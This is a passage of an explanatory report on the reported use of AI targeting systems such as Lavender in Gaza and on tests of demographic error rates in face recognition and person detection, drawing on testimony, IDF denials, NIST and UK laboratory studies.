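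Both sides therefore agree that Lavender combines intelligence about people and that analysts used it. They disagree about whether it scores people and whether analysts checked its results independently.

The army's denial that it scores people is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by one of its own officers. "Col. Yoav", who headed Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said the army had used it in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. His team ranked the results and set a threshold. He stressed that people make the decisions. He did not name Lavender, but the army's denial to the Guardian covers any AI system that predicts who is a militant.

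The IDF cites its rules for checking targets, while the officers describe what they did. Readers can't tell from the rules how people followed them in October 2023, or from anonymous testimony how common a practice was across the army. IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani said that every intelligence target needs the approval of an intelligence officer and a field commander, which could be true even if the first approval took 20 seconds. The two accounts conflict over the IDF's claim that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, because listening for a man's voice does not verify that.

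Calling the software a database does not settle whether the army used it to choose people to attack. UPI (2024) noted that Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of supposed Hamas members is in effect a list of potential targets. The army holds the records that would settle the question, including the scores, the threshold on each day and the time each officer spent reviewing targets. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that it had not been possible to document when and where the army used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

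### From a name to a house

Two other systems dealt with where to bomb. Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", proposes buildings that may have a military use. According to the Belgian peace research institute GRIP (2025), it generates up to 100 targets a day, while human analysts used to find about 50 a year. The IDF says that Habsora only suggests objects for an analyst to examine, and that it was first used operationally in 2021.

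Habsora alone cannot explain the pace of bombing. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in Gaza in the first 35 days of the war, to 10 November 2023 (Ben Daniel, 2026, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*). That is about 430 a day, and more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014. At 100 targets a day, Habsora would have supplied at most 3,500 of them. The rest must have come from targets the army already had, other intelligence or lists of people.

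The second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked listed people and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. Sources told +972 Magazine that the army attacked junior militants at home because this was easier. The surveillance system could link almost everyone in Gaza to a house, but could not find a fighter in a tunnel as easily. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

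Each step after the scoring could add its own error. The last three rows of the table are based on the end of the investigation, which the website Green Social Thought republished.

| Step | What officers reportedly relied on | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| List a person | A score above the threshold | A rescue worker's calls resemble a militant's |
| Link him to a phone | Records of who used which number | He has given the phone to his brother |
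| Confirm him | A male voice | The brother passes the check |
| Find him at home | An alert from the tracking software | He leaves before the bomb falls |
| Count the others in the house | Pre-war residents, reduced by the share thought to have fled | Another family has moved in |
| Check the result | A report that the building was destroyed | Nobody learns who died |

B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes involved phones that a militant had given to a son, an older brother or another man. The army then bombed that man in his house with his family.

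Hours could pass between an alert and a strike. One source described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved elsewhere with his family by the time the bomb fell at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building. Officers did not always recheck a target's location before a strike.

The estimate of how many other people were in a house mattered because the army set limits on civilian deaths in advance. Two sources said it allowed 15 or 20 for each junior militant. B. said the limit fell to five after a week and then rose again. Software made the estimate by reducing the house's pre-war number of residents by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left, so a house with ten residents counted as five if half the area had fled. If all ten had stayed and taken in another family of ten, a strike could have killed 20 civilians even though the estimate was within the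 limit of five.

For comparison, General Peter Gersten, who helped run the American campaign against the Islamic State, said that the limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level commander in that campaign was typically zero. The IDF denies using fixed limits and says it assesses every strike individually.

The army's choice of bomb also led to civilian deaths. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets to save expensive ones, which meant destroying the whole house. A., another officer, said a typical calculation was one Hamas member and ten civilians, usually women and children. If the army made 100 such strikes, everyone in each house died and ten of the listed men were civilians, the strikes would kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. With a perfect list, the army would make only 90 strikes but still kill 900 civilians.

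In this example, a single wrong name leads to 11 civilian deaths. But about nine in ten of the civilian deaths come from bombing people at home, which better software would not change. UN figures are consistent with attacks of this kind. In the first month of the war, 6,120 of the dead, more than half the total, belonged to 1,340 families. The figures do not show which strikes began with Lavender, and in this war the army reportedly stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior targets.

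### Why officers checked for a man's voice

Several sources said that the only required human check on a junior target was whether the person was male. The military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their ranks, so if a listed person turned out to be a woman, the machine had probably made a mistake. The check was a sensible and quick way to catch errors of that type, such as when a militant had passed his phone to his wife.

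The check did almost nothing to protect civilian men. Half the population is male, so a man's voice is hardly any evidence that he is a fighter. Suppose 1,000 people score above the threshold and 100 of them are civilians, 30 women and 70 men. The check removes the 30 women, which lowers the share of wrong names from 10% to about 7%. The software may have had no bias between the sexes, but the human check after it produces a demographic differential, because the only civilians still at risk of being listed are men.

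Because sex determined who could become a target, women were less likely to be listed, but they could still die when the army bombed a listed man's home. A wrongly listed man was likely to live with his wife, mother or sisters, and the army treated their deaths as collateral damage.

Filtering by age was even less strict. One source said that militants are normally over 17 "but that was not a condition", and that Lavender marked some minors. A teenage boy whose voice has broken would pass the check that a target was a man.

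The law does not treat sex or age as proof that someone is a lawful target, as the American manual that Sari cites makes clear for men of military age. The IDF considers any member of an organised armed group's military wing a lawful target, while the ICRC counts only members whose continuous role is to fight. On either view, an officer has to establish something about the man's membership or conduct, which his voice does not reveal. Emelie Andersin concludes in the Lieber Institute analysis that such a superficial check can never satisfy the rule of distinction, even if officers relied on it only occasionally.

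### Face recognition at the checkpoints

Israel also used facial recognition to search for people on a watchlist in Gaza. The New York Times' *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* (2024) reported that the programme began in late 2023 as a search for Israeli hostages. Unit 8200 then used it to look for people with ties to Hamas and other groups. Soldiers carried cameras equipped with the technology and set up others at checkpoints on the roads that Palestinians used to flee the fighting.

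The software came from Corsight, an Israeli company. One officer said it worked poorly on grainy footage and partly hidden faces, and that it had wrongly identified some people as connected to Hamas. Officers also used Google Photos, a free service for storing pictures. They uploaded a database of known people to it and searched for the same faces in other images. One officer thought Google Photos worked better than the alternatives when only a small part of a face was visible.

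Corsight declined to comment on the programme. The company said on its website that its technology could recognise a face with less than half of it visible, and its president had written that it worked at extreme angles, in darkness and from drones. This claim is hard to reconcile with the officer's experience, though "works" does not specify how often. Google said that its service "does not provide identities for unknown people in photographs". That is true but largely irrelevant, because the army supplied the identities itself.

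The best-known case involved a correct match. On 19 November 2023 the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha was carrying his three-year-old son through a checkpoint on his way to Egypt when soldiers told him to step out of the crowd. Half an hour later they called him by his full name, though he said he had not shown any identification. Israeli officers told The New York Times that the cameras had identified him and that software had found him on a list of wanted people.

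The system identified him correctly, but he was wrongly listed as a Hamas operative. Someone in his home town had named him as one, and the officers said his file held no specific intelligence to support this. He denied any connection to Hamas. He said soldiers beat and interrogated him for two days and called it a "mistake" when they released him. The army said at the time that it had questioned him because of intelligence about contacts between civilians and terrorist organisations. Perfect face recognition would have led to the same result, because the system looked for people whom Palestinian prisoners had named when asked to identify people from their communities.

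Abu Toha could be released because the system led soldiers to detain him, and they could then question him and admit an error. A man whom Lavender misidentified had no such chance. There is less evidence that the army linked faces to its bombing lists. The Turkish broadcaster TRT World, summarising another outlet's investigation, reported that the army used custom face recognition to compare images with the Lavender database, and that some of the images showed suspects' relatives. Andersin is more cautious and discusses what would happen if Lavender received such data.

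No one has published how often the checkpoint cameras were wrong, or whether they were wrong more often for some people than others. Poor light, movement and odd angles make false matches more likely, and laboratory tests have found that error rates can differ with race, sex and age.

### What later testimony and studies have added

In September 2026 Abraham returned to the subject in a documentary, *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) say in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. One described hundreds of cases in which he knew from surveillance that a family was going about its normal life, and then approved the bombing of the house. The directors also say that in many cases the intended target was not there.

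The film broadens the evidence but is not independent of the earlier reporting. Abraham also reported the 2024 investigation, and he and Szor had already published some of the soldiers' testimony in articles. The larger number of witnesses still matters, because 24 soldiers are less likely than six to share one unit's habits or one grievance.

The IDF rejected the film's allegations on 11 September, saying nobody could verify the witnesses' identities or whether they had served in the army. Three days later its chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, ordered a review of possible legal action and an examination of whether someone had leaked classified material, according to Ben Kimon's *‘Blood libel’* (2026). In a detailed reply on 1 October, the IDF described the testimony as anonymous, uncorroborated and from junior intelligence personnel, according to i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not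 justify distorting the facts'* (2026).

The army concedes more in the last description than in the first, because it treats the witnesses as intelligence staff. It may still be right that junior staff saw only part of the process, and a commander or lawyer could later have rejected targets they had passed. The army also denied letting AI select targets, approving strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths or ignoring the results of strikes, as Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*.

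Legal studies have focused on what the law implies if the testimony is accurate. Andersin argued in October 2025 that continuing to use a system with known errors and no safeguard would be unlawful if civilian deaths were foreseeable. Woodcock and Rehak argued in June 2026 that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of war. Neither study was based on access to the software or its records, so they strengthen the legal conclusion but add no facts about the system. A UN commission has found that Israel committed genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies. That finding concerns the conduct of the war as a whole and does not depend on how Lavender worked.

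How much difference the software made is also disputed. Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders intended mass killing from the start and that AI supplied the means. He thinks it also split the bombing into thousands of decisions that each looked legally defensible. His claim about legal appearance is stronger than his claim about means, because a government prepared to bomb without targets would not have needed Lavender to cause great destruction. According to an account he cites, the chief of staff told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu two days into the war that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets", and told him to bring down buildings.

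The timing also limits how many of the deaths Lavender can explain. Gaza's health ministry had recorded about 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks and more than 72,000 by February 2026. Abraham's sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure and partly because most of the homes were already damaged or destroyed. Much of the killing therefore happened after the period covered by the testimony about Lavender, and other targeting methods and ground fighting must account for most of those later deaths.

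This evidence does not show that anyone used similar lists in the 2026 war with Iran. The officers' testimony about Lavender concerns Gaza, and the IDF describes its database as covering armed groups there. Rehak attributes the data behind Lavender to Israel's control over Gaza. Israel has no such control over Iran, so scoring nearly every resident and linking each one to a house would be much harder there. A short list of senior commanders would need far less data, and analysts could compile one with or without AI. The death of a commander at home in Iran would therefore not, on its own, be evidence that software had listed him.

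## Tests of face recognition across race, sex and age

Public laboratories, working mostly for border agencies and police forces, have tested the kind of face recognition that Israel's army used at checkpoints in Gaza and counted its mistakes by sex, age and origin. Many of the programs they tested were far more likely to mistake one African or East Asian woman for another than one Eastern European man for another.

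### From a face to a score

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the largest of these tests. *Face Recognition* (2026), by Patrick Grother, who works on them, describes how the software works. It finds a face in a picture and lines it up in a standard position. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, then turns the face into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network on many photographs of many people, adjusting it until two pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. No single number in the list stands for a nameable feature such as the width of the nose.

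The software compares two faces by computing a similarity score from their templates, and the system's owner sets the lowest score that counts as a match. Each developer uses its own scale, so a score of 0.8 in one product cannot be compared with a 0.8 in another. NIST warns in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that the score is not the probability that two pictures show the same person.

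### One photograph against one, or against a list

A border gate makes a single comparison, between the traveller's face and the passport photograph. A false negative sends the traveller to a staffed desk, and a false positive lets someone through on another person's passport. In a watchlist search, every face on the list adds another chance of a false positive, and the person harmed may be someone who is not on it.

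If the chance that software wrongly matches two different people is p, the chance that it matches a stranger to at least one person on a list of N is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or roughly N × p while that product is small. Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and software that wrongly matches one pair in a million. One visitor in 2,000 then sets off a false alarm, or five a day among 10,000 visitors. If one real cheat also sets off an alarm that day, five of the six alarms are false. A list ten times as long would cause roughly ten times as many false alarms unless the casino raised the threshold, although some search algorithms keep the rate roughly constant as the list grows.

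False alarms depend on who is on the list as well as how long it is, because the software mostly mistakes strangers for people of the same sex, age and origin. Grother illustrates this with a list of 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The software wrongly matches one pair in 100,000 within the smaller group and one in 10 million within the larger, and never confuses the groups with each other. If 1,000 strangers from each group walk past, about 200 from the smaller group and 8 from the larger set off a false alarm. The smaller group makes up a fifth of the list but accounts for 96% of these false alarms.

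Owners also use search results in different ways. Police investigators often have the software return a fixed number of best candidates, whatever their scores. If the wanted person is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, and a human has to reject them all. Grother uses the term "lights out" identification for a system that reports only candidates scoring above a threshold and treats them as correct without review. An autonomous weapon that searched a watchlist would work this way.

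### Gender Shades and programs that guess sex

Many people first heard of unequal errors through *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. The study tested programs that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman, so it did not measure how well software recognises individuals.

Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each face by skin tone. They then tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. The programs made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

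| Company | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

All three companies released new versions within seven months. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and reported the results shown in the last column in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested Amazon's program, which the original study had not covered, and it misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. Developers could evidently remove much of the gap quickly once it was public. But the retest used the same photographs, so it may overstate the programs' improvement on other faces.

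IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw its features that guess sex and age. Other companies still develop programs that estimate age. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that differences in accuracy between demographic groups are shrinking among the newest programs.

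### NIST's study of 189 algorithms

In December 2019 NIST published a much larger study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects*, which did test identification. It ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. The photographs were American police mugshots and pictures from visa and immigration applications and border crossings.

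NIST measured how often face recognition algorithms wrongly matched photographs of two different people of the same sex, age group and origin, an error called a false positive. Each algorithm used the same match threshold for everyone. Depending on the algorithm, the highest false positive rate in any group was 10 to more than 100 times the lowest. In the immigration photographs, the rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. Rates were also higher for women than for men, and higher for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults.

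False negatives differed much less, often by less than a factor of three. The ranking of groups also depended on who built the software. Grother noted in a later summary that some Chinese algorithms produced more false positives on European faces.

NIST found that most of the algorithms had unequal error rates across groups, but it could not detect any difference in false positives in a few developers' very accurate watchlist-search algorithms. The study therefore suggests that such differences affected most face recognition software in 2019, but it does not show that they are unavoidable. NIST advised owners to know their own algorithm.

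### What NIST measures now

The gaps remain in some recent software. In June 2026, Grother showed results for an algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023. At a single threshold, it wrongly matched about one pair in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. The rate for the Nigerian women was more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men.

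NIST also runs a watchlist test, which it last described in December 2025. The list holds border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 people, and NIST searches it with good-quality pictures from application offices. NIST has no records of ethnicity, so it uses country of birth as a stand-in and groups people by sex and by four regions. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that about 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not on the list return a false match.

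One algorithm NIST cites has a false positive rate about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. At the threshold used, around 40% of searches for East Asian women not on the list would return a false match. NIST also cites a rate 19 times higher for West African women. For some other algorithms, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women.

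Part of these differences comes from the list. It contains 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 Eastern European women and 11,000 West African women, so an East Asian woman has far more chances of matching someone like her. If false matches occur mostly within a group and rise in proportion to its size, then for a single comparison the 200-fold gap for East Asian women shrinks to about 60-fold, and the 19-fold gap for West African women grows to about 50-fold. NIST cautions that the rates apply only to this list and are useful mainly for comparing algorithms. An army's watchlist would have a different composition and would probably be concentrated on a single population, so the people living around its targets would have the most possible lookalikes on it.

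### The British police database

British police search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database to identify unknown faces, usually from security cameras, phones or social media. They run around 25,000 searches a month. The Home Office, the interior ministry, commissioned a test of the search software, version 5.5 of a product from the German company Cognitec, and published the results in December 2025 as the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*.

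Britain's national measurement institute photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and police cadets. It mixed their pictures into a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of men and women. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. With no minimum match score set, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people in the database.

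The six right-hand columns of the table below show how often a search for a person who was not in the database returned someone else.

| Threshold | Right person found | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
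| 0.80 | 99.0% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a setting of 0.80, the rate for Black women is almost 100 times the rate for white women. That ratio is imprecise, because only 60 Black women took part and the figure for white women is based on very few errors. Allowing for sampling error, the rate for Black women is probably between about 5% and 15%, still far above the rate for white women.

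Skin colour alone does not explain the results either. Black men had fewer false positives than Asian men at every threshold where either group had any. People under 42 had more false positives than older people, with 5.2% among those aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% among those aged 42 to 76.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives, but the miss rate then differed by race. The software found 99% of the Asian men who were in the database, 91% of the white men and 83% of the Black men. A miss benefits a person the police are looking for, because the software fails to identify them.

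In a police search, a false positive harms the person in the database who looks like the suspect. The laboratory therefore also calculated who would appear as the top wrong candidate at a threshold of 0.70. If police searched for equal numbers from each group, Black women would make up 37% of those candidates and white men 4%. If searches matched the demographic mix of arrests, Black women would make up 9% and white men 29%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. But the bias still affects the second calculation. By the laboratory's figures, Black women are about 1% of those arrested and white men 69%, so Black women appear among the wrong candidates about nine times as often as their share of searches would suggest.

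### How police and government responded

In its *Summary* (2025) of the findings, the Home Office said the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It said a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match, and that police had reissued their training and guidance. The ministry had bought a replacement algorithm, which it planned to test in early 2026, and had asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter.

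The Home Office did not mention that police chiefs had known about the problem for more than a year. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the chiefs learned of it in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. They reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained about getting fewer leads. The share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Lavender's operators reportedly also lowered their threshold when they ran short of targets.

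Some of the lost matches were surely false, but the documents do not show how many. At the highest threshold in the laboratory's test, the software still found 92% of the people it should have. Real searches often start from grainy security footage, which tends to give lower scores, so the police probably lost more genuine leads at the higher threshold than the test suggests.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police use. According to the Home Office's summary, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large.

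The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, also learned of the bias only in late 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to the documents Wilding and Boffey saw. Nobody knows how many people the police questioned because of a wrong match.

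### Why the errors differ

False negatives depend heavily on the photograph. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that a camera set for average skin can underexpose dark faces and overexpose very fair ones, which loses detail in both cases. A camera at a fixed height also photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. Better lighting and an adjustable camera can reduce these errors.

False positive rates differ between groups even in excellent photographs. According to NIST, this happens because an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people in some groups than in others. The cause may be that its training images included few members of the higher-scoring groups. A network trained mostly on European faces learns less about what distinguishes one Nigerian woman from another, so it tends to give them similar templates. The Chinese algorithms that do well on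 Chinese faces fit this explanation, but outsiders usually can't test it directly because developers rarely publish their training data.

Training data may not explain all the differences in error rates. Close relatives look alike, and Apple warns that its Face ID phone lock is more likely to confuse siblings and children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed.

When everyone is held to the same threshold, these differences in scores become differences in error rates. In the police test, Black men had a false positive rate of 0.4% at a threshold of 0.80. The rate for Asian men fell to 0.4% only at 0.85, and the rate for Black women only at a still higher threshold. NIST notes that a system normally uses one fixed threshold because it cannot adjust to the person in the picture.

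An owner could in principle set a separate threshold for each group. The software would first have to guess the sex and ethnicity of a stranger on camera, the kind of guess that went wrong in Gender Shades, and a wrong guess would apply the wrong threshold. The owner would also be openly treating people differently by race.

### How well the remedies work

Developers can reduce the gap with broader training data and better methods, but customers benefit only if they install the updated software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was current. Cognitec told the site that its updates had significantly reduced bias, but the laboratory did not test the newer version.

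The Home Office's replacement comes from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and photographs as the Cognitec test. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 on Idemia's scale, the software found every person who was in the database and returned no matches for people who were not, so its accuracy did not differ between groups.

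Outside that range the differences returned, though they were smaller than Cognitec's. At a low threshold that gave false positives in 5% of searches, the rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for people over 41. At a high threshold that missed 5% of the people in the database, the software found 95% of Black men and 90% of Black women.

The perfect result calls for some caution, because the laboratory chose the range after seeing the scores. The range runs roughly from the highest score of any wrong match to the lowest score of any right one, so no threshold within it could produce an error on these photographs. Its width is still evidence that the algorithm separates people well. But the test included only 60 Black women, so finding no lookalikes for them is compatible with up to about one Black woman in 20 having a lookalike in the database.

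The Home Office relies most on human review as a safeguard. Grother reports that people are much worse than good algorithms at comparing unfamiliar faces, particularly when they are tired, hurried or untrained, or when the faces belong to a group they seldom see. The software also makes the reviewers' task unusually hard, because it selects the strangers who look most like the suspect. Reviewers can help when they use other information, such as where the person was at the time.

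People acting on a face recognition match do not always use evidence that contradicts it. Police in the United States arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a false match and held her for 11 hours, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors by March 2026. It also describes the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose staff confronted customers because of false alarms. Regulators found more false alarms in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. These cases do not give an error rate, since nobody has counted the correct matches that the same systems produced.

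### Blur, distance and angle

Face recognition software works best on a sharp, evenly lit face turned no more than about five degrees from the camera, but the leading algorithms have become much better at handling other images. Grother added his own 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million people and searched it with later photographs. In 2026, ten algorithms ranked him first with a high score on photographs that included a full profile and a view from a steep angle.

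Distance and head angle can cause false positives as well as misses. A distant face may fill only a small part of the image, and Grother shows that a face only 32 by 24 pixels in size can score highly against the wrong person. Turning the head sideways also raises both kinds of error. Grother lists low resolution alongside demographic effects as a cause of false alarms in live surveillance.

Faces also change with time, especially young ones. When Grother's colleagues searched for people using reference photographs that were ten years old, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys who had been in their early teens when photographed. Accuracy was best for people aged 30 to 60. Face recognition will therefore miss many adults whose watchlist photographs were taken when they were teenagers.

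The most realistic of these tests used video of people walking in the street. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) examined software from Corsight, which supplied Israel's army in Gaza, though the army may have used a different version. The video came from police operations in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, where 401 volunteers walked past the cameras, most of them ten times. The laboratory searched for them in a watchlist of 180,000 faces.

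| Threshold | Listed people found | False alerts, all volunteers | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 87% | 0.05% | 0.33% | 0.00% |
| 55 | 89% | 0.17% | 0.83% | 0.00% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.52% | 2.67% | 0.00% |
| 45 | 94% | 1.20% | 5.02% | 0.00% |
| 40 | 95% | 2.93% | 10.24% | 0.24% |

The laboratory judged the software equitable at thresholds of 55 and above, where differences between groups were not statistically significant. The differences fell short of significance partly because there were few errors to compare. At 55, all seven false alerts came from three people, none of them white. Seven alerts are too few to rule out a gap between groups.

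The seven alerts also show that false positives are not spread randomly across people. Someone who resembles a listed person can set off alerts repeatedly, so the system may stop a few people again and again even when the average false positive rate is low.

Shorter lists greatly reduce false alerts. The laboratory estimated that with 18,000 faces on the list and a threshold of 55, one passer-by in 5,700 would set off a false alert. At that rate, one of the Oxford Street operations, which filmed about 35,000 people, would have produced about six false alerts in a day. If ten listed people had walked past, the system would have found about nine of them, and two in five of all alerts would have been wrong.

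Conditions on the street affected the hit rate about as much as the volunteers' background did. The rate ranged from 84% to 93% across places and days, and from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men across groups defined by ethnicity and sex. All five days were bright and sunny, and the laboratory had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones. The same software would probably identify fewer people at night, in smoke or from a moving drone.

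### Where the gaps have closed, and where they remain

Some suppliers and officials argue, with good evidence, that the problem is largely historical. Idemia's algorithm made no errors on the photographs on which Cognitec's did so badly. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had achieved top results in NIST's latest watchlist test, with false positives among the most evenly spread across groups. According to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, an earlier test of the software that police in London and South Wales use found no difference between groups in searches of still photographs.

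The claim holds for the best current algorithms when the photographs are sharp and the system's owner has set the threshold well. It also holds in a weaker sense for clear street video. If the threshold is high and the watchlist is short, false alerts are so rare that few people are affected, even when the rate is much higher for one group than for another.

The gap in error rates between groups varies by product, and NIST's examples range from threefold to 200-fold. Even good software can have a large gap if the threshold is set too low. Corsight's false alert rate for Black women rose from below 1% at a threshold of 55 to above 10% at 40, while the rate for white women stayed near zero. Lowering the threshold over that range increased the share of people on the watchlist it found by just six points, from 89% to 95%.

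Errors can also return when the database is larger. The British police search about 19 million photographs, roughly a hundred times as many as in the laboratory's test. At a threshold of 0.85, Cognitec's software returned a wrong person in 0.2% of test searches. If false positives rose in proportion to the size of the database, about 20% of real searches for people who are not in it would return a wrong person, and the groups with the highest false positive rates in the test would account for most of these errors.

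Differences between groups are least understood for faces that are small, blurred or turned away. NIST's comparison of groups matches good photographs against border pictures of medium quality, and the street test used volunteers in sunshine. Grother's examples show that poor images add false positives, but not whether they add more for some groups than for others. Error rates that have become similar across groups on passport photographs may therefore still differ on faces 32 pixels high.

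## Tests of person detection on streets and from the air

Face recognition needs a clear view of a face, which a drone often doesn't have. The drone has to find a person in a wide scene and perhaps work out what kind of person it is. Researchers have tested person detection mainly for self-driving cars, which must avoid people, and for drones that search for missing people.

A person detector errs when it misses someone or when it mistakes an object, such as a bush, for a person (a false positive). The tests count labelling a farmer "person" as correct, even if the detector belongs to a weapon that attacks everyone it finds. They can't compare false positives between groups of people, because the objects mistaken for people have no age or sex, so their results for men and women, or for adults and children, mostly measure misses.

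The consequence of failing to detect a person depends on the machine. A self-driving car may run the person over. A weapon that attacks anyone it finds would leave the person alone, but a weapon designed to hold back when civilians are near would attack because it had not detected them.

### Skin tone, sex and age on the street

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, tested whether detectors find pedestrians of different skin tones equally well. They sorted people in car-camera pictures from New York and the San Francisco area into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups, using a scale that doctors developed to predict sunburn. They kept only people who were large enough in the picture to judge, which left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the test set. They then ran eight ready-made detectors on this set.

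The gap in scores between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people depended on how precisely the detector had to place its box. The score combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. Under a strict rule, the average score was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. Under a looser rule, which accepts a box that roughly covers the person, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally often but drew less exact boxes around darker-skinned people. A rough box is probably enough for a car to brake or a drone to pick a target.

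Wilson and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was small. They calculated that a score based on 100 people could be off by 17 points, and that confirming a five-point gap would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. The gap they found remained when they excluded partly hidden people. Giving darker-skinned people more weight in training narrowed it somewhat without lowering the scores for lighter-skinned people.

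Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, ran eight detectors on four sets of street images and labelled thousands of pedestrians by sex and age. The title reflects their early result that detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people. The final version, renamed *Bias Behind the Wheel*, replaces that result with a difference of only 0.4 points in the other direction.

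| Group | Missed, all images | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker-skinned people | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The nearly equal results by skin tone are consistent with the earlier study. Li and colleagues used the skin-tone labels that Wilson's team made and counted a person as found under the looser rule.

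The gap between adults and children is much larger, and all eight detectors showed it. The images contained only 591 labelled children, but the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set. Li and colleagues think the likely cause is size, since children take up less of the picture. One of the best detectors missed 5% of adults and 26% of children, while the worst missed 45% of adults and 61% of children. The better detector missed fewer children, but it was five times as likely to miss a child as an adult, compared with 1.4 times for the worst.

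### Posture and faces
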